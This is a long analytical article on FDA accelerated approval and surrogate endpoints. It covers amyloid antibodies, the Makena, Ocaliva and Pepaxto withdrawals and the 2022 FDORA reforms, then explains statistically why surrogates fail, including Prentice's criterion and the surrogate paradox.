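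Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, published in April 2026, was more critical. The review pooled 17 trials with 20,342 people, called the drugs' effect on cognition and dementia severity after 18 months "trivial," and recommended that research move to other targets. Many Alzheimer's researchers objected. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that 15 of the 17 trials tested drugs that had failed or that companies had withdrawn.

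The objection is a good one. Averaging drugs that remove little plaque with drugs that remove most of it gives a misleading estimate for the drugs that doctors now prescribe. The average also can't support Cochrane's further conclusion that successful removal of amyloid seems unrelated to meaningful benefit, because many of the trials did not achieve successful removal. Still, the trials of lecanemab and donanemab alone show a modest benefit, and Cochrane's doubts about whether patients would notice it do not depend on the older drugs.

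### Whether plaque predicts the benefit of a new drug

A regulator who relies on plaque needs the change in plaque to predict whether the next drug will help. Evidence that two antibodies work is not enough to show this. Chen and colleagues, several of whom work at Biogen, make the strongest case that plaque does predict benefit. Across the newer antibodies, groups that lost more plaque relative to placebo also tended to have a larger clinical benefit. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect match, was 0.78 with all the groups included and 0.84 without ENGAGE's high-dose group.

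Other analysts have disagreed about similar data. Ackley and colleagues pooled 14 trials and concluded that reducing amyloid does not substantially improve cognition. Another team corrected inconsistencies in the data, added newer trials and found a statistically significant benefit. Both conclusions can be true if the benefit is real but small. In a later paper, *Reanalysis of the A4 Study to Formally Evaluate Amyloid Removal* (Ackley, Flanders and colleagues, 2025), Ackley's group complains that limited access to individual patients' data has hindered better tests of the surrogate.

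A correlation across many groups can also hide poor predictions among drugs that clear a lot of plaque, the only ones for which a company would seek approval on this surrogate. Six late-stage trials have tested such drugs: EMERGE, ENGAGE and the four in the table. In three of them, treated patients declined significantly less than those on placebo. In GRADUATE I, gantenerumab removed slightly more plaque than lecanemab had in Clarity AD, but its estimated benefit was smaller even though the trial lasted nine months longer. One plausible explanation is that gantenerumab works slowly, so its patients may have spent less time with low plaque. If so, a regulator would also need to know how fast plaque has to fall, which nobody has established.

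Despite these results, plaque is probably still useful for rejecting an amyloid antibody that hardly lowers it and for choosing doses. The estimates favored the drug in five of the six trials, and some of the failed trials may have been too small to detect a modest effect. Plaque is a much weaker basis for approval, because the expected benefit is so small that a slightly less effective or more dangerous drug could leave patients worse off.

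Plaque clearance is even weaker evidence of benefit for drugs that work differently from lecanemab. Lecanemab also binds soluble clumps of amyloid that PET scans cannot detect, and part of its benefit may come from removing them. A drug that cleared plaque but left the soluble clumps could produce the same scan result but help patients less.

The surrogate may become more important as companies move to earlier treatment. In 2024 FDA proposed that biomarkers alone might serve as the main endpoint in trials of people who have Alzheimer's changes in the brain but no symptoms. A clinical trial in these people takes many years, which strengthens the practical case for a surrogate, but no trial has yet shown that removing their plaque protects them. Solanezumab did not slow their cognitive decline over four and a half years, but it only slowed the buildup of plaque and did not remove it. TRAILBLAZER-ALZ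 3 is a better test because it uses donanemab, which does remove plaque. That trial was still under way in September 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026). Roche has considered seeking accelerated approval for its newest Alzheimer's drug, according to BioPharma Dive's *Trendline on Alzheimer's disease*.

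## When the confirmatory trial fails: Makena and Ocaliva

Biogen ended aducanumab's confirmatory trial before it could produce a result. Other companies have finished theirs and found no benefit. When that happens, FDA has to get the drug off the market. For Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, this took four and a half years from the last patient's final visit in the trial.

### Makena and the PROLONG trial

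Makena is a synthetic relative of progesterone, a hormone that helps maintain pregnancy. Doctors gave it weekly to women pregnant with one baby who had gone into labor too early in a previous pregnancy. The main evidence was a 2003 trial of 463 such women, summarized in *Prevention of Preterm Birth with Progesterone*. Of the women on the drug, 36.3% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% of those on the placebo. The trial's safety board stopped recruitment early because it thought the benefit was already clear.

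Babies born early are more likely to die or to have lung disease or bleeding in the brain, so FDA expected fewer early births to mean healthier babies. The 2003 trial was too small to test this. FDA granted Makena accelerated approval in February 2011 and required a larger trial, PROLONG. The agency classed early birth as an intermediate clinical endpoint, but that endpoint stood in for the baby's health, as a surrogate would.

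*17-OHPC to Prevent Recurrent Preterm Birth in Singleton Gestations (PROLONG Study)* (Blackwell, Gyamfi-Bannerman and colleagues, 2020) reports results for 1,708 women. In the drug group, 11.0% of women gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% in the placebo group (relative risk 0.95, 0.71–1.26). Among the newborns, 5.6% in the drug group and 5.0% in the placebo group died or had a serious complication.

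Makena did not reduce early births in PROLONG, so the trial could not test whether reducing them makes babies healthier, and its failure is not evidence that early birth is a bad surrogate. The 2003 result was probably exaggerated or a fluke. A confirmatory trial can expose that kind of error as well as a bad surrogate.

According to *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023), Covis Pharma, which had bought Makena's manufacturer, argued that PROLONG failed because it had enrolled women at lower risk, most of them outside the US. FDA's staff replied that Makena had not worked in any of PROLONG's planned subgroups, and that the 2003 trial gave no sign that the drug worked better in women at higher risk.

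Covis's argument about risk had merit, since the investigators had expected 30% of the placebo group to give birth before 35 weeks, nearly three times the actual rate. Even so, PROLONG's confidence interval excludes a reduction of one-third, the reduction the 2003 trial found for births before 37 weeks. PROLONG included too few American women (391) to show whether Makena helped them in particular.

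### Twelve years on the market

FDA's drug center proposed withdrawing Makena on October 5, 2020, and the company asked for a hearing nine days later. FDA took until August 2021 to grant the hearing and until October 2022 to hold it. In between, the two sides argued over documents and procedure. The advisory committee then voted 15 to 0 that PROLONG had not confirmed a benefit for babies, which Covis had already conceded. It voted 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show Makena prevented early births. FDA withdrew the drug in April 2023, 30 months after the proposal, and refused the company's request for a delay (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*).

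The legal process drew most of the criticism, but it took only two and a half of Makena's twelve years on the market. Another two years passed between the last visit in PROLONG and FDA's proposal. For the other seven years and eight months, PROLONG was still running, although it had enrolled its first patient more than a year before the approval.

### Ocaliva and Pepaxto

FDA approved Ocaliva in 2016 for primary biliary cholangitis, a disease that destroys the small bile ducts in the liver. The surrogate was alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that rises in the blood when bile cannot drain properly. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the confirmatory evidence presented in 2024 showed no improvement in deaths, liver transplants and other outcomes. In medical records, patients on the drug did better than untreated patients, but this comparison was not randomized.

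FDA's advisers voted that the results did not support full approval, and the agency refused to grant it. But it left Ocaliva on sale under the original accelerated approval while it considered more data. In 2025 it identified further safety concerns, stopped clinical trials of the drug and asked the manufacturer, Intercept, to withdraw it. Intercept agreed. Kaltenboeck and colleagues call it an open question whether Ocaliva should have stayed available in the meantime. The case for waiting looks weak, because doctors had already seen serious liver injuries in patients taking the drug and no randomized trial had shown that it helped them live longer or avoid a transplant.

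FDA withdrew approval of Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma, under a faster procedure that Congress created in 2022. The withdrawal took seven months from proposal to completion, even though the company, Oncopeptides, appealed. That figure makes the process look somewhat better than it was. FDA had warned doctors about extra deaths in the confirmatory trial in July 2021, two years before it formally proposed withdrawal, and Oncopeptides had stopped selling the drug in the US in October 2021.

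### What the 2022 law changed

The new procedure is part of the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA), which Congress passed in December 2022 after the aducanumab controversy. The law also changed what happens before and during a confirmatory trial.

FDA can now require that the trial be under way before approval and set enrollment targets, milestones and a completion date. In draft guidance, it says it will set these no later than the day of approval. While the trial runs, the company must report its progress every 180 days instead of once a year. To withdraw a drug, FDA must give notice and reasons, hear any appeal and take public comments, but it no longer has to hold the kind of hearing that delayed Makena's withdrawal. Makena stayed under the old rules because FDA had proposed withdrawing it before the law passed.

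FDA has been inconsistent in requiring confirmatory trials to be under way before approval. Tobolowsky, Raver and Valentine (2025), in *When is a Confirmatory Trial "Underway"*, compare two decisions. In February 2024, FDA approved Amtagvi for melanoma when its confirmatory trial had randomly assigned 5 of a planned 670 patients. In March, it refused to approve odronextamab for two types of lymphoma because the randomized part of the confirmatory trials had not begun. FDA's later draft guidance says the agency may require full enrollment before approval if patients would be hard to recruit afterwards, but it sets no minimum for other cases.

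The requirement is hardest to meet for very rare diseases. Fewer than 150 Americans are living with Barth syndrome, an inherited disease that weakens the heart and muscles. Stealth BioTherapeutics had planned to pay for the confirmatory trial of its Barth syndrome drug by selling a voucher for faster FDA review, but it would receive the voucher only if FDA approved the drug. FDA did so in September 2025 and gave the company until early 2026 to begin enrolling patients.

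### Late trials and faster withdrawals

A federal inspector general found in 2022 that of the 104 drugs with incomplete confirmatory trials, 35 had trials that were behind schedule. Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, counted 24 overdue trial requirements in January 2026, 20 of them for cancer drugs. Half were less than about five months late, but seven were more than a year late. This looks like progress, although the two counts used different methods. A trial with a generous deadline can also take many years without being counted as late in either.

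The figures for cancer drugs, which Kaltenboeck and colleagues collected, show a clearer change.

| Accelerated approvals for cancer | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Uses withdrawn | 6 (1999–2021) | 25 (since 2021) |
| Average time to withdrawal | 9.5 years (1992–2013) | 3.2 years (2014–2024) |
| Average time to full approval | 4.3 years (1992–2013) | 2.3 years (2014–2024) |

The fall in average times is probably smaller than it looks. The periods probably refer to when FDA approved the drugs, and a drug approved in 2020 could not yet have taken nine years to fail. If so, the later average leaves out the slowest cases and will rise as they are added.

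The rise in withdrawals is harder to dismiss, but FDORA doesn't account for all of it. FDA's cancer center had begun reviewing its old accelerated approvals in 2021, before the law passed, and most companies withdrew their drugs when FDA asked. Only the makers of Makena, Pepaxto and bevacizumab have ever contested a withdrawal. The new procedure may still discourage companies from refusing, since they gain less if an appeal delays withdrawal by months instead of years.

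A recent withdrawal happened without a public fight. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that FDA withdrew the approval for this use on September 30, 2026, after the confirmatory trial failed to show longer survival. The drug had been on sale for six years. It remains approved for a different stage of the same disease, so doctors can still prescribe it for the withdrawn use if insurers will pay. Insurers often pay in such cases. Medicare, for example, spent an estimated $224 million between 2017 and 2019 on withdrawn uses of ten cancer drugs.

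### Why the trials take so long

Makena was already standard care in the US while PROLONG was recruiting, so American women had little reason to risk a placebo, and FDA asked for only 10% of participants to come from North America. In the end, 23% were American. The shortage of American participants slowed the trial and gave Covis its main argument for dismissing the result.

Folotyn, a lymphoma drug, is a more extreme example. The FDA approved it in 2009 with no confirmatory trial under way. Doctors adopted it, enrolling trial patients became harder, and the drug changed owners. The current trial should finish in 2030, 21 years after approval.

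Companies also earn money from a drug while its confirmatory trial is unfinished. Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on drugs whose confirmatory trials were late. A company can delay a trial without meaning to, by putting its best staff and its money into projects where finishing sooner brings in more revenue. Finishing a confirmatory trial can instead end a drug's sales. Drug companies told Kaltenboeck and colleagues that the great majority of them act in good faith, which may be true, but they would still have this incentive.

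BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials 'Underway'?* (2025) cites a 2022 NPR finding that 42% of outstanding confirmatory trials had taken a year or more to start or had not started. According to research cited by Kaltenboeck and colleagues, confirmatory evidence tends to come later for drugs that had safety concerns or little sign of benefit when the FDA approved them.

The FDA granted accelerated approval to Oxbryta, a pill for sickle cell disease, in 2019 because it raised hemoglobin. Later data linked the drug to more of the painful crises that the disease causes and to a higher risk of death, and Pfizer withdrew it in 2024.

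### Wrong approvals as the price of early access

Defenders of accelerated approval reply that the program should approve some drugs that later fail. If they all worked, FDA would be demanding too much evidence at the start, and patients would die waiting for good drugs. On this view, the withdrawal of bevacizumab's breast cancer approval was a success, and many of the people Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed described it that way.

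The argument is right about approvals, but it has little bearing on how long a failed drug should stay on sale. The harm from a wrong approval grows with every year of use, so faster trials and withdrawals would let FDA accept the same risk of wrong approvals with less harm to patients. Some advocates of early access also criticize the delays. Gregg Gonsalves, who campaigned for faster approval of AIDS drugs in the 1980s, says in NPR's *Drugmakers are slow to prove medicines that got a fast track* (2023) that the bargain is "broken in a way that needs serious repair."

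The reply also depends on patients knowing what they are agreeing to. Patient advocates told Kaltenboeck and colleagues that many patients don't know their drug has only accelerated approval. A later correction also can't help someone who has already received a one-time gene therapy.

### Proposals to retire failed surrogates

FDA has no routine process for reconsidering a surrogate after a confirmatory trial fails. Ocaliva's confirmatory trial failed, yet in the summer of 2024 FDA granted accelerated approval to two other drugs for the same liver disease, elafibranor and seladelpar, because they lowered the same enzyme.

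The Federation of American Scientists' memo *Confirming Hope* proposes that advisory committees review the surrogates on FDA's list every year, and that Congress let FDA retire those with no clear link to patients' outcomes. Federal research agencies would pay for studies testing the surrogates, since a company has little reason to prove that its own surrogate doesn't work. Companies are likely to object that this would slow new drugs, the memo says, but they would waste less money on endpoints that don't predict outcomes.

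Retiring a surrogate after one failure would be a mistake. Torcetrapib lowered LDL cholesterol but increased deaths, and a strict rule would have made FDA abandon one of its best surrogates because of one toxic drug. Ocaliva's failure is also hard to interpret. Lowering alkaline phosphatase may not help patients, or it may help them while the drug injures their livers in some other way. A review of a surrogate would have to consider several drugs together, and for many surrogates there is only one.

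Annual reviews also seem too frequent, because the list has more than 200 entries and outcome trials take years. FDA has lost staff to layoffs and already struggles to enforce its demands. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) describes a required safety study of Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, that had enrolled 21 of 300 planned patients about four years after approval. Tavneos did not use the accelerated pathway, so late studies are a wider problem than the one FDORA addressed. The agency's leadership is also unsettled, since the White House withdrew its nominee for commissioner in November 2026, although analysts quoted in *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton* (Gardner, 2026) did not expect this to disrupt the agency's work.

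Kaltenboeck and colleagues suggest that FDA publish, at the time of approval, how large a clinical benefit it expects from the change in the surrogate and when that benefit should appear. If the confirmatory trial failed, FDA would publish an account of what went wrong. This would make it harder to redefine success afterwards, and other companies could learn from the failure. Congress would probably have to change the confidentiality rules that limit what FDA can disclose.

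### Tying price to evidence

Other proposals would change what a company earns before it finishes its trial. Public insurers could demand a rebate until the company confirms a benefit, or cap the price at roughly the cost of making the drug. Either would give companies a reason to finish the trial sooner. Manufacturers object that small companies need early sales to pay for the trial, which is a serious problem for drugs like the one for Barth syndrome. Companies can also raise the list price in advance to make up for a rebate.

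Kaltenboeck and colleagues prefer to set the price at or below the value of the expected benefit to patients, and to adjust it as evidence arrives. A drug with a 50% chance of working would cost about half as much as the same drug with proven benefits. This is the most attractive of the pricing proposals, because it pays for promising drugs without treating their benefit as certain. But the price must be able to rise after a successful trial, and Medicare and Medicaid currently penalize companies that raise prices faster than inflation. Unless those rules change, a company would still have good reason to start high.

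Some insurers have gone further on their own. Independence Blue Cross announced that it would not cover drugs with accelerated approval during their first 18 months. Like Medicare's limits on amyloid antibodies, this protects the budget but restricts early access.

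## Why surrogates fail, and how they are tested

Whether one failed drug should discredit a surrogate depends on why the drug failed. Torcetrapib's failure was little reason to doubt LDL cholesterol as a surrogate, because the drug was toxic, but dalcetrapib's failure was good reason to doubt HDL. In 1996 the statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets described the main ways a surrogate can fail. The surrogate may not lie on the causal path from the disease to the outcome. The disease may also harm patients through other paths that the surrogate misses. Finally, the drug may have effects that are independent of the disease process.

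### The routes to failure

A surrogate can predict outcomes well without causing them. Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, give the example of pregnant women with HIV. Women with low CD4 counts are more likely to infect their babies, but raising the count with interleukin-2 late in pregnancy would not protect the baby. A high viral load causes both the low count and the infection, so a drug has to lower the viral load to prevent infection.

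Whooping cough vaccines show how surrogates can fail when a disease has several paths. In a Swedish trial, one vaccine prevented 85% of cases and another only 58%, yet the weaker vaccine produced more of the two antibodies that researchers regarded as the leading surrogates. The better vaccine probably worked better because of immune responses against other parts of the bacterium, which those two tests did not measure.

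A surrogate can also make a good drug look useless. Children with chronic granulomatous disease have white blood cells that cannot kill certain bacteria. Investigators testing interferon gamma considered using bacterial killing as the main endpoint, which would have made the trial smaller and shorter. They counted serious infections instead and found 70% fewer, although the drug had no detectable effect on bacterial killing.

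Even a surrogate on the main causal path can mislead if nobody knows how large or how fast the change must be to help patients. Reteplase and alteplase dissolve the clots that cause heart attacks. In one trial, blood flow was normal 90 minutes after treatment in 60% of patients on reteplase and 45% on alteplase. But in a later trial of 15,000 patients, slightly more died on reteplase (7.43%) than on alteplase (7.22%). Researchers re-examined the earlier trial only after seeing this result, and found that at 30 minutes blood flow had been normal in fewer patients on reteplase (27%) than on alteplase (39%). This early lag may explain why reteplase did not reduce deaths.

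### The cases compared

The table assigns each earlier case to its most likely route.

| Treatment | Surrogate | Effect on surrogate | What happened to patients | Likely route of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluoride | Bone density | Raised | No fewer fractures | Off-pathway effect |
| Encainide, flecainide | Extra heartbeats | Suppressed | More deaths | Off-pathway effect |
| Rosiglitazone, saxagliptin | HbA1c | Lowered | More heart failure | Off-pathway effect |
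| Intensive diabetes treatment (ACCORD) | HbA1c | Lowered to 6.4% | More deaths | Unclear |
| Early zidovudine | CD4 count | Raised slightly | No gain in survival | Effect too small or brief |
| Interleukin-2 | CD4 count | Raised substantially | No clear benefit | Not on causal path |
| Torcetrapib | HDL and LDL | Improved both | More deaths | Off-pathway effect |
| Dalcetrapib, niacin | HDL | Raised | No clear benefit | Not on causal path |
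| Pelacarsen | Lipoprotein(a) | Lowered by 78% | No fewer heart attacks or strokes | Unclear |
| Hormone therapy | LDL | Lowered by 11% | No fewer heart attacks | Off-pathway effect |
| Fialuridine | Hepatitis B virus in blood | Lowered sharply | Deaths from liver failure | Off-pathway effect |
| Bevacizumab (breast cancer) | Progression-free survival | Lengthened | No measurable gain in survival | Unclear |
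| Venetoclax (myeloma) | Progression-free survival | Roughly doubled | More early deaths | Off-pathway effect |
| Exon-skipping drugs | Dystrophin | Raised to 6% of normal at most | No clear benefit | Effect too small |
| Elevidys | Micro-dystrophin | Reached 34% of normal | Missed main goal; some deaths | Unclear; off-pathway effect for the deaths |
| Aducanumab, gantenerumab | Amyloid plaque | Removed much of it | Slower decline in one of four trials | Other disease paths, or removed too late |
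| Makena | Early births | Reduced in the first trial only | No healthier babies | Surrogate result did not repeat |
| Ocaliva | Alkaline phosphatase | Lowered | No fewer deaths or transplants | Unclear |
| Oxbryta | Hemoglobin | Raised | More painful crises and deaths | Probably off-pathway effect |

Off-pathway effects are the most common entry, but this is not an estimate of how often they occur. These cases were included because something went wrong, and a drug that kills people attracts more investigation than one that has no effect.

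Several cases do not fit neatly into explanations of why surrogates fail. A later trial did not reproduce Makena's effect on early births, so it could not test whether that surrogate predicts clinical benefit. Bevacizumab may have had a survival benefit too small to detect. Fleming and Powers attribute the extra deaths in ACCORD to off-target effects, possibly low blood sugar, but the ACCORD investigators could not confirm this. Elevidys is hard to classify because its surrogate measured the protein that the gene therapy itself produces.

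Some drugs also failed for more than one reason. Torcetrapib was toxic, and the HDL it raised probably did not protect anyone. In CAST, the drugs caused fatal heart rhythms, but the trial could not show whether suppressing extra beats with a harmless drug would have helped.

### A formula for the total effect

A simple formula separates these possibilities:

Effect on outcome = (effect on surrogate × effect of surrogate on outcome) + off-pathway effect

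A trial that measures only the surrogate estimates the treatment's effect on the surrogate. Estimating the surrogate's effect on the outcome, and the treatment's effects through other pathways, requires other evidence. If the surrogate is not on the causal path, even a large change in it does not affect the outcome. Effects through other pathways can be good or bad. Interferon gamma, for example, helped children entirely through effects that the bacterial killing test missed.

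CAST measured only the total change in deaths, a rise of 4.8 percentage points, so it could not separate the effect of suppressing extra beats from the off-pathway harm. If suppression did nothing, the harm was 4.8 points. If suppression lowered deaths by 1 point, the harm was 5.8 points. Only 3.5% of the placebo group died, so suppression could not have lowered deaths by more than 3.5 points, and the harm was at most 8.3 points.

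Torcetrapib allows a better estimate, because statin trials had already measured the effect of lowering LDL. The fall in LDL should have cut cardiovascular events by about one in eight, but events rose by 25%. Because relative risks multiply, the drug's other effects must have raised the rate by about 43% (1.25 / 0.875 ≈ 1.43), more than the net 25% increase seen in the trial.

The formula assumes that each unit of change in the surrogate brings the same clinical benefit. ACCORD makes that doubtful for HbA1c. The formula also assumes that averages can be multiplied, which fails when patients differ in certain ways.

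### Prentice's criterion

The most common mistake is to assume that anything correlated with an outcome can serve as a surrogate for it. Fleming and DeMets warned against this in the phrase "a correlate does not a surrogate make." Cancer patients whose tumors shrink live longer than those whose tumors don't, but they may have been at lower risk to begin with, like the patients who responded to the drugs in CAST.

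The Normal Hematocrit trial, for example, enrolled 1,233 people with kidney failure, who often have too few red blood cells. They took either a standard or a high dose of Epogen, a drug that stimulates the body to make more. Hematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells, was the natural surrogate. Across both groups combined, the risk of death was about 30% lower for every ten-point rise in hematocrit. The high dose raised hematocrit as intended, but it also raised the rate of death or heart attack by 30%. Fleming and Powers attribute the increase partly to blood clots.

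In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test, in which a surrogate should capture the whole effect of the treatment on the outcome. Once a patient's surrogate value is known, knowing which treatment they received should not improve the prediction of the outcome. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes how to check this by modeling the outcome using the treatment, then adding the surrogate to see whether the treatment's apparent effect disappears.

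Hematocrit fails this test. Patients with higher hematocrits did better, but the high-dose group did worse overall despite having higher hematocrits. So among patients with the same hematocrit, those on the high dose must have done worse, which means the drug harmed them in some way that hematocrit did not reflect.

Prentice's criterion is hard to use in practice. It requires a trial that measures the clinical outcome, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. A trial may also find no treatment effect remaining after adjusting for the surrogate only because the trial is too small to detect one. Researchers have tried to estimate what share of a treatment's effect the surrogate explains, but Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, note that this has proved statistically difficult and that newer methods depend on untestable assumptions.

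A deeper problem is that randomization makes the treated and untreated groups alike at the start, but not the patients in each group who later reach the same surrogate value. Someone who reaches a normal hematocrit only on a high dose may be sicker than someone who reaches it on a low one. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* argues more generally that a model that ignores common causes of the surrogate and the outcome can satisfy Prentice's criterion without showing that one effect causes the other.

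The criterion also concerns averages. In *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017) construct an example that satisfies it perfectly. Half of the patients with a poor surrogate result do well, as do three-quarters of those with a good result, whether or not they receive the treatment. The treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate, and a better surrogate never hurts anyone. Yet the treatment harms 23.5% of patients and helps about 26.5%, so on balance 3 more patients in every 100 do well with it.

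### The surrogate paradox

In the Normal Hematocrit trial, the treatment improved the surrogate, and patients with better surrogate values had better outcomes, yet the treatment harmed patients. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007) introduced the term "surrogate paradox" for this pattern. The most obvious cause is an off-pathway harm that outweighs the benefit, but the paradox can also occur when a drug has no off-pathway effect.

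Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, repeat an invented example about heart rhythm drugs. In the example, 300 of every 1,000 patients are fragile and will die unless their extra beats stop, while the other 700 are sturdy and will nearly all live either way. Nobody can tell the two groups apart. A randomized trial gives 1,000 patients the drug and 1,000 a placebo.

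| | Fragile (300) | Sturdy (700) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats suppressed on placebo | 294 | 14 | 308 |
| Beats suppressed on drug | 237 | 693 | 930 |
| Survival if beats are suppressed | 98% | 99% | |
| Survival if beats continue | 0% | 98% | |
| Survivors on placebo | 288 | 686 | 974 |
| Survivors on drug | 232 | 693 | 925 |

The drug triples the share of patients whose abnormal heartbeats are suppressed, raising it by 62 percentage points. Suppression raises survival by 98 percentage points in fragile patients and 1 point in sturdy ones, an average of 30 points. Multiplying 62% by 30% gives an expected gain of about 187 survivors per 1,000 patients, but there are actually 49 fewer survivors per 1,000.

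The prediction fails because the drug suppresses beats mainly in sturdy patients, who hardly need suppression, and stops working properly in some of the fragile patients, whose lives depend on it. The improvement in the surrogate therefore comes from the sturdy patients, even though nearly all the value of suppression is in the fragile ones. Fragility is a hidden confounder, an unmeasured trait that affects both the surrogate and the outcome.

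Randomization doesn't prevent this. It puts about the same number of fragile patients in each group, so a trial that counted deaths would reveal the harm. But it doesn't control which patients' beats the drug suppresses, and in a trial that counted only beats, the drug would look highly successful. The numbers are contrived, and a hidden trait usually does less damage. The paradox can arise this way only if the trait changes both how the drug affects the surrogate and how much the surrogate affects the outcome.

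Yin and colleagues show that researchers can sometimes rule out the paradox by showing that the surrogate's average effect on the outcome is large enough. The required size depends on how often the surrogate and the outcome occur together without the drug, and on how often the surrogate is favorable with it. In the example, suppression would have to raise survival by more than 37 points on average, but it raises it by only 30. The basic version of the rule assumes that the drug has no off-pathway effects, though these are usually the main worry. It also requires a trustworthy estimate of how changing the surrogate affects the outcome, which a correlation cannot provide.

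### Validation across many trials

Researchers usually address these difficulties by collecting many randomized trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. They plot each trial as a point, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on the horizontal axis and its effect on the outcome on the vertical axis. If the points lie close to a line, researchers can use a treatment's effect on the surrogate in a new trial to predict its effect on the outcome.

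R-squared measures how closely the points fit the line. It is the share of the variation between trials in the treatment effect on the outcome that is explained by the effect on the surrogate. At 1, every point lies on the line, and at 0, the effect on the surrogate doesn't help predict the effect on the outcome. R-squared doesn't indicate how large the benefit is, because the points can lie close to a line that is almost flat.

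This trial-level relationship can be very different from the relationship among patients. Buyse and colleagues compare two surrogates in breast cancer.

| Surrogate | Outcome | Trials (patients) | Trial-level R-squared (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cancer left at surgery after drug treatment | Time without recurrence or other events | 12 (11,955) | 0.03 (0.00–0.25) |
| Time without recurrence or death after surgery, HER2-positive cancer | Overall survival | 8 (21,480) | 0.85 (0.67–1.00) |

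Patients with no cancer left at surgery had less than half the rate of later events (hazard ratio 0.44), so the finding is a very good sign for an individual patient. But treatments that cleared more cancers did not reliably prevent more events. Some cancers may be both easier to clear and less likely to return. Doctors may also give stronger treatment to patients who still have cancer at surgery, which would reduce the later difference between the groups. The 12 trials tested very different treatments in a mixture of breast cancers, so the surrogate might work better within one subtype. The FDA accepts it for accelerated approval but wants evidence of long-term benefit before full approval.

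The second surrogate is much more useful. In these trials it took about 6 years for a fifth of patients to have a recurrence or die, and about 13 years for a fifth to die. Using this surrogate could therefore halve the length of a trial. However, the R-squared of 0.85 may be slightly too high, because the analysis left out one trial whose result did not fit.

Blood pressure has been through the most demanding validation. In 2005 FDA's advisers considered an analysis of randomized trials covering about 500,000 patients. Researchers examined five classes of drug separately, since each might have its own off-pathway effects. A larger fall in blood pressure predicted fewer strokes very well, but it predicted heart attacks and deaths less reliably, and heart failure poorly. A surrogate's validity thus depends on the outcome. HbA1c, for example, is valid for damage to small blood vessels but nearly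 useless for heart disease.

A high R-squared can also decline over time. In advanced bowel cancer, 10 trials with 1,744 patients gave an R-squared of 0.98 between effects on progression-free survival and effects on overall survival. A later analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients gave 0.46. The confidence intervals don't overlap, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. It probably happened because patients in the later trials had more effective drugs available once their cancer progressed.

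Because of this uncertainty, a small effect on a surrogate may not be enough to predict any benefit. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) describes the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that would allow a confident prediction of benefit. A weak surrogate needs a large effect, and a very weak one may have no usable threshold. FDA could have used such a threshold for dystrophin if there had been enough earlier trials to estimate one, but there were none.

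### Why validation may not carry over to a new drug

Validation relies on the new drug resembling the old ones. The points on the graph include the off-pathway effects of the earlier drugs. If those effects were small or similar from drug to drug, the points can lie close to a line, and the line will predict the results of the next drug of the same type. A drug with a new mechanism can have quite different off-pathway effects, which the graph doesn't show.

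Fleming and Powers use torcetrapib as their example because the evidence for cholesterol as a surrogate had come from statins. They argue that evidence for a surrogate from one drug can support its use with another only if the two drugs have similar off-target effects, similar effects on the disease's other pathways, and effects of similar size and duration on the surrogate's pathway. Even with the same drug, a surrogate can predict the clinical outcome in one group of patients but not in another.

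Taken strictly, these conditions would make surrogates useless for new drugs, because nobody knows all of a new drug's effects in advance. Evidence from several unrelated mechanisms, as with LDL, is a reasonable compromise. It leaves the drug's own toxicity as the main uncertainty. A company can reduce that uncertainty with safety studies, though probably not as much as a large outcome trial would.

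### How much surrogate trials overstate benefit

Trials that use surrogates tend to report larger effects than trials that measure outcomes that matter to patients. Ciani and colleagues cite their earlier comparison of the two kinds of trial, which found a ratio of odds ratios of 1.46 (confidence interval 1.05–2.04). A ratio of 1 would mean that both kinds found equally large effects. If trials of patient outcomes found that a treatment reduced the odds of a bad outcome by 10% (an odds ratio of 0.90), a ratio of 1.46 would correspond to a reduction of about 38% in surrogate trials (an odds ratio of 0.62). The confidence interval is wide, so the exaggeration could be as small as 5% or more than twofold.

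The comparison involved different trials, usually of different drugs, so something other than the endpoint may explain part of the gap. *Treatment effect bias in randomised controlled trials using surrogate outcomes*, a preliminary analysis of trials published in 2005 and 2006, matched 138 surrogate trials with 132 others on patients, type of treatment, journal and year to limit this problem, but the matched trials could still test different drugs. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* compared trials from before and after FDA approval and also found larger effects in the surrogate trials, but it included only three later trials with patient-relevant outcomes.

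The larger effects may be real. A blood pressure pill should change blood pressure more than it changes the risk of stroke, which has other causes too. The mistake is to treat the effect on blood pressure as the effect on stroke risk, and published trials don't always help readers avoid it. Ciani and colleagues cite a review of 626 trials, 107 of which used a surrogate as the main outcome. Only a third of those 107 reports discussed whether anyone had validated the surrogate.

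### How different a new trial can be

Researchers often have only one earlier trial that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. The usual methods assume that the relationship between the two will be the same in the next trial. Hsiao and colleagues instead calculate how far the relationship could change before the surrogate paradox became likely.

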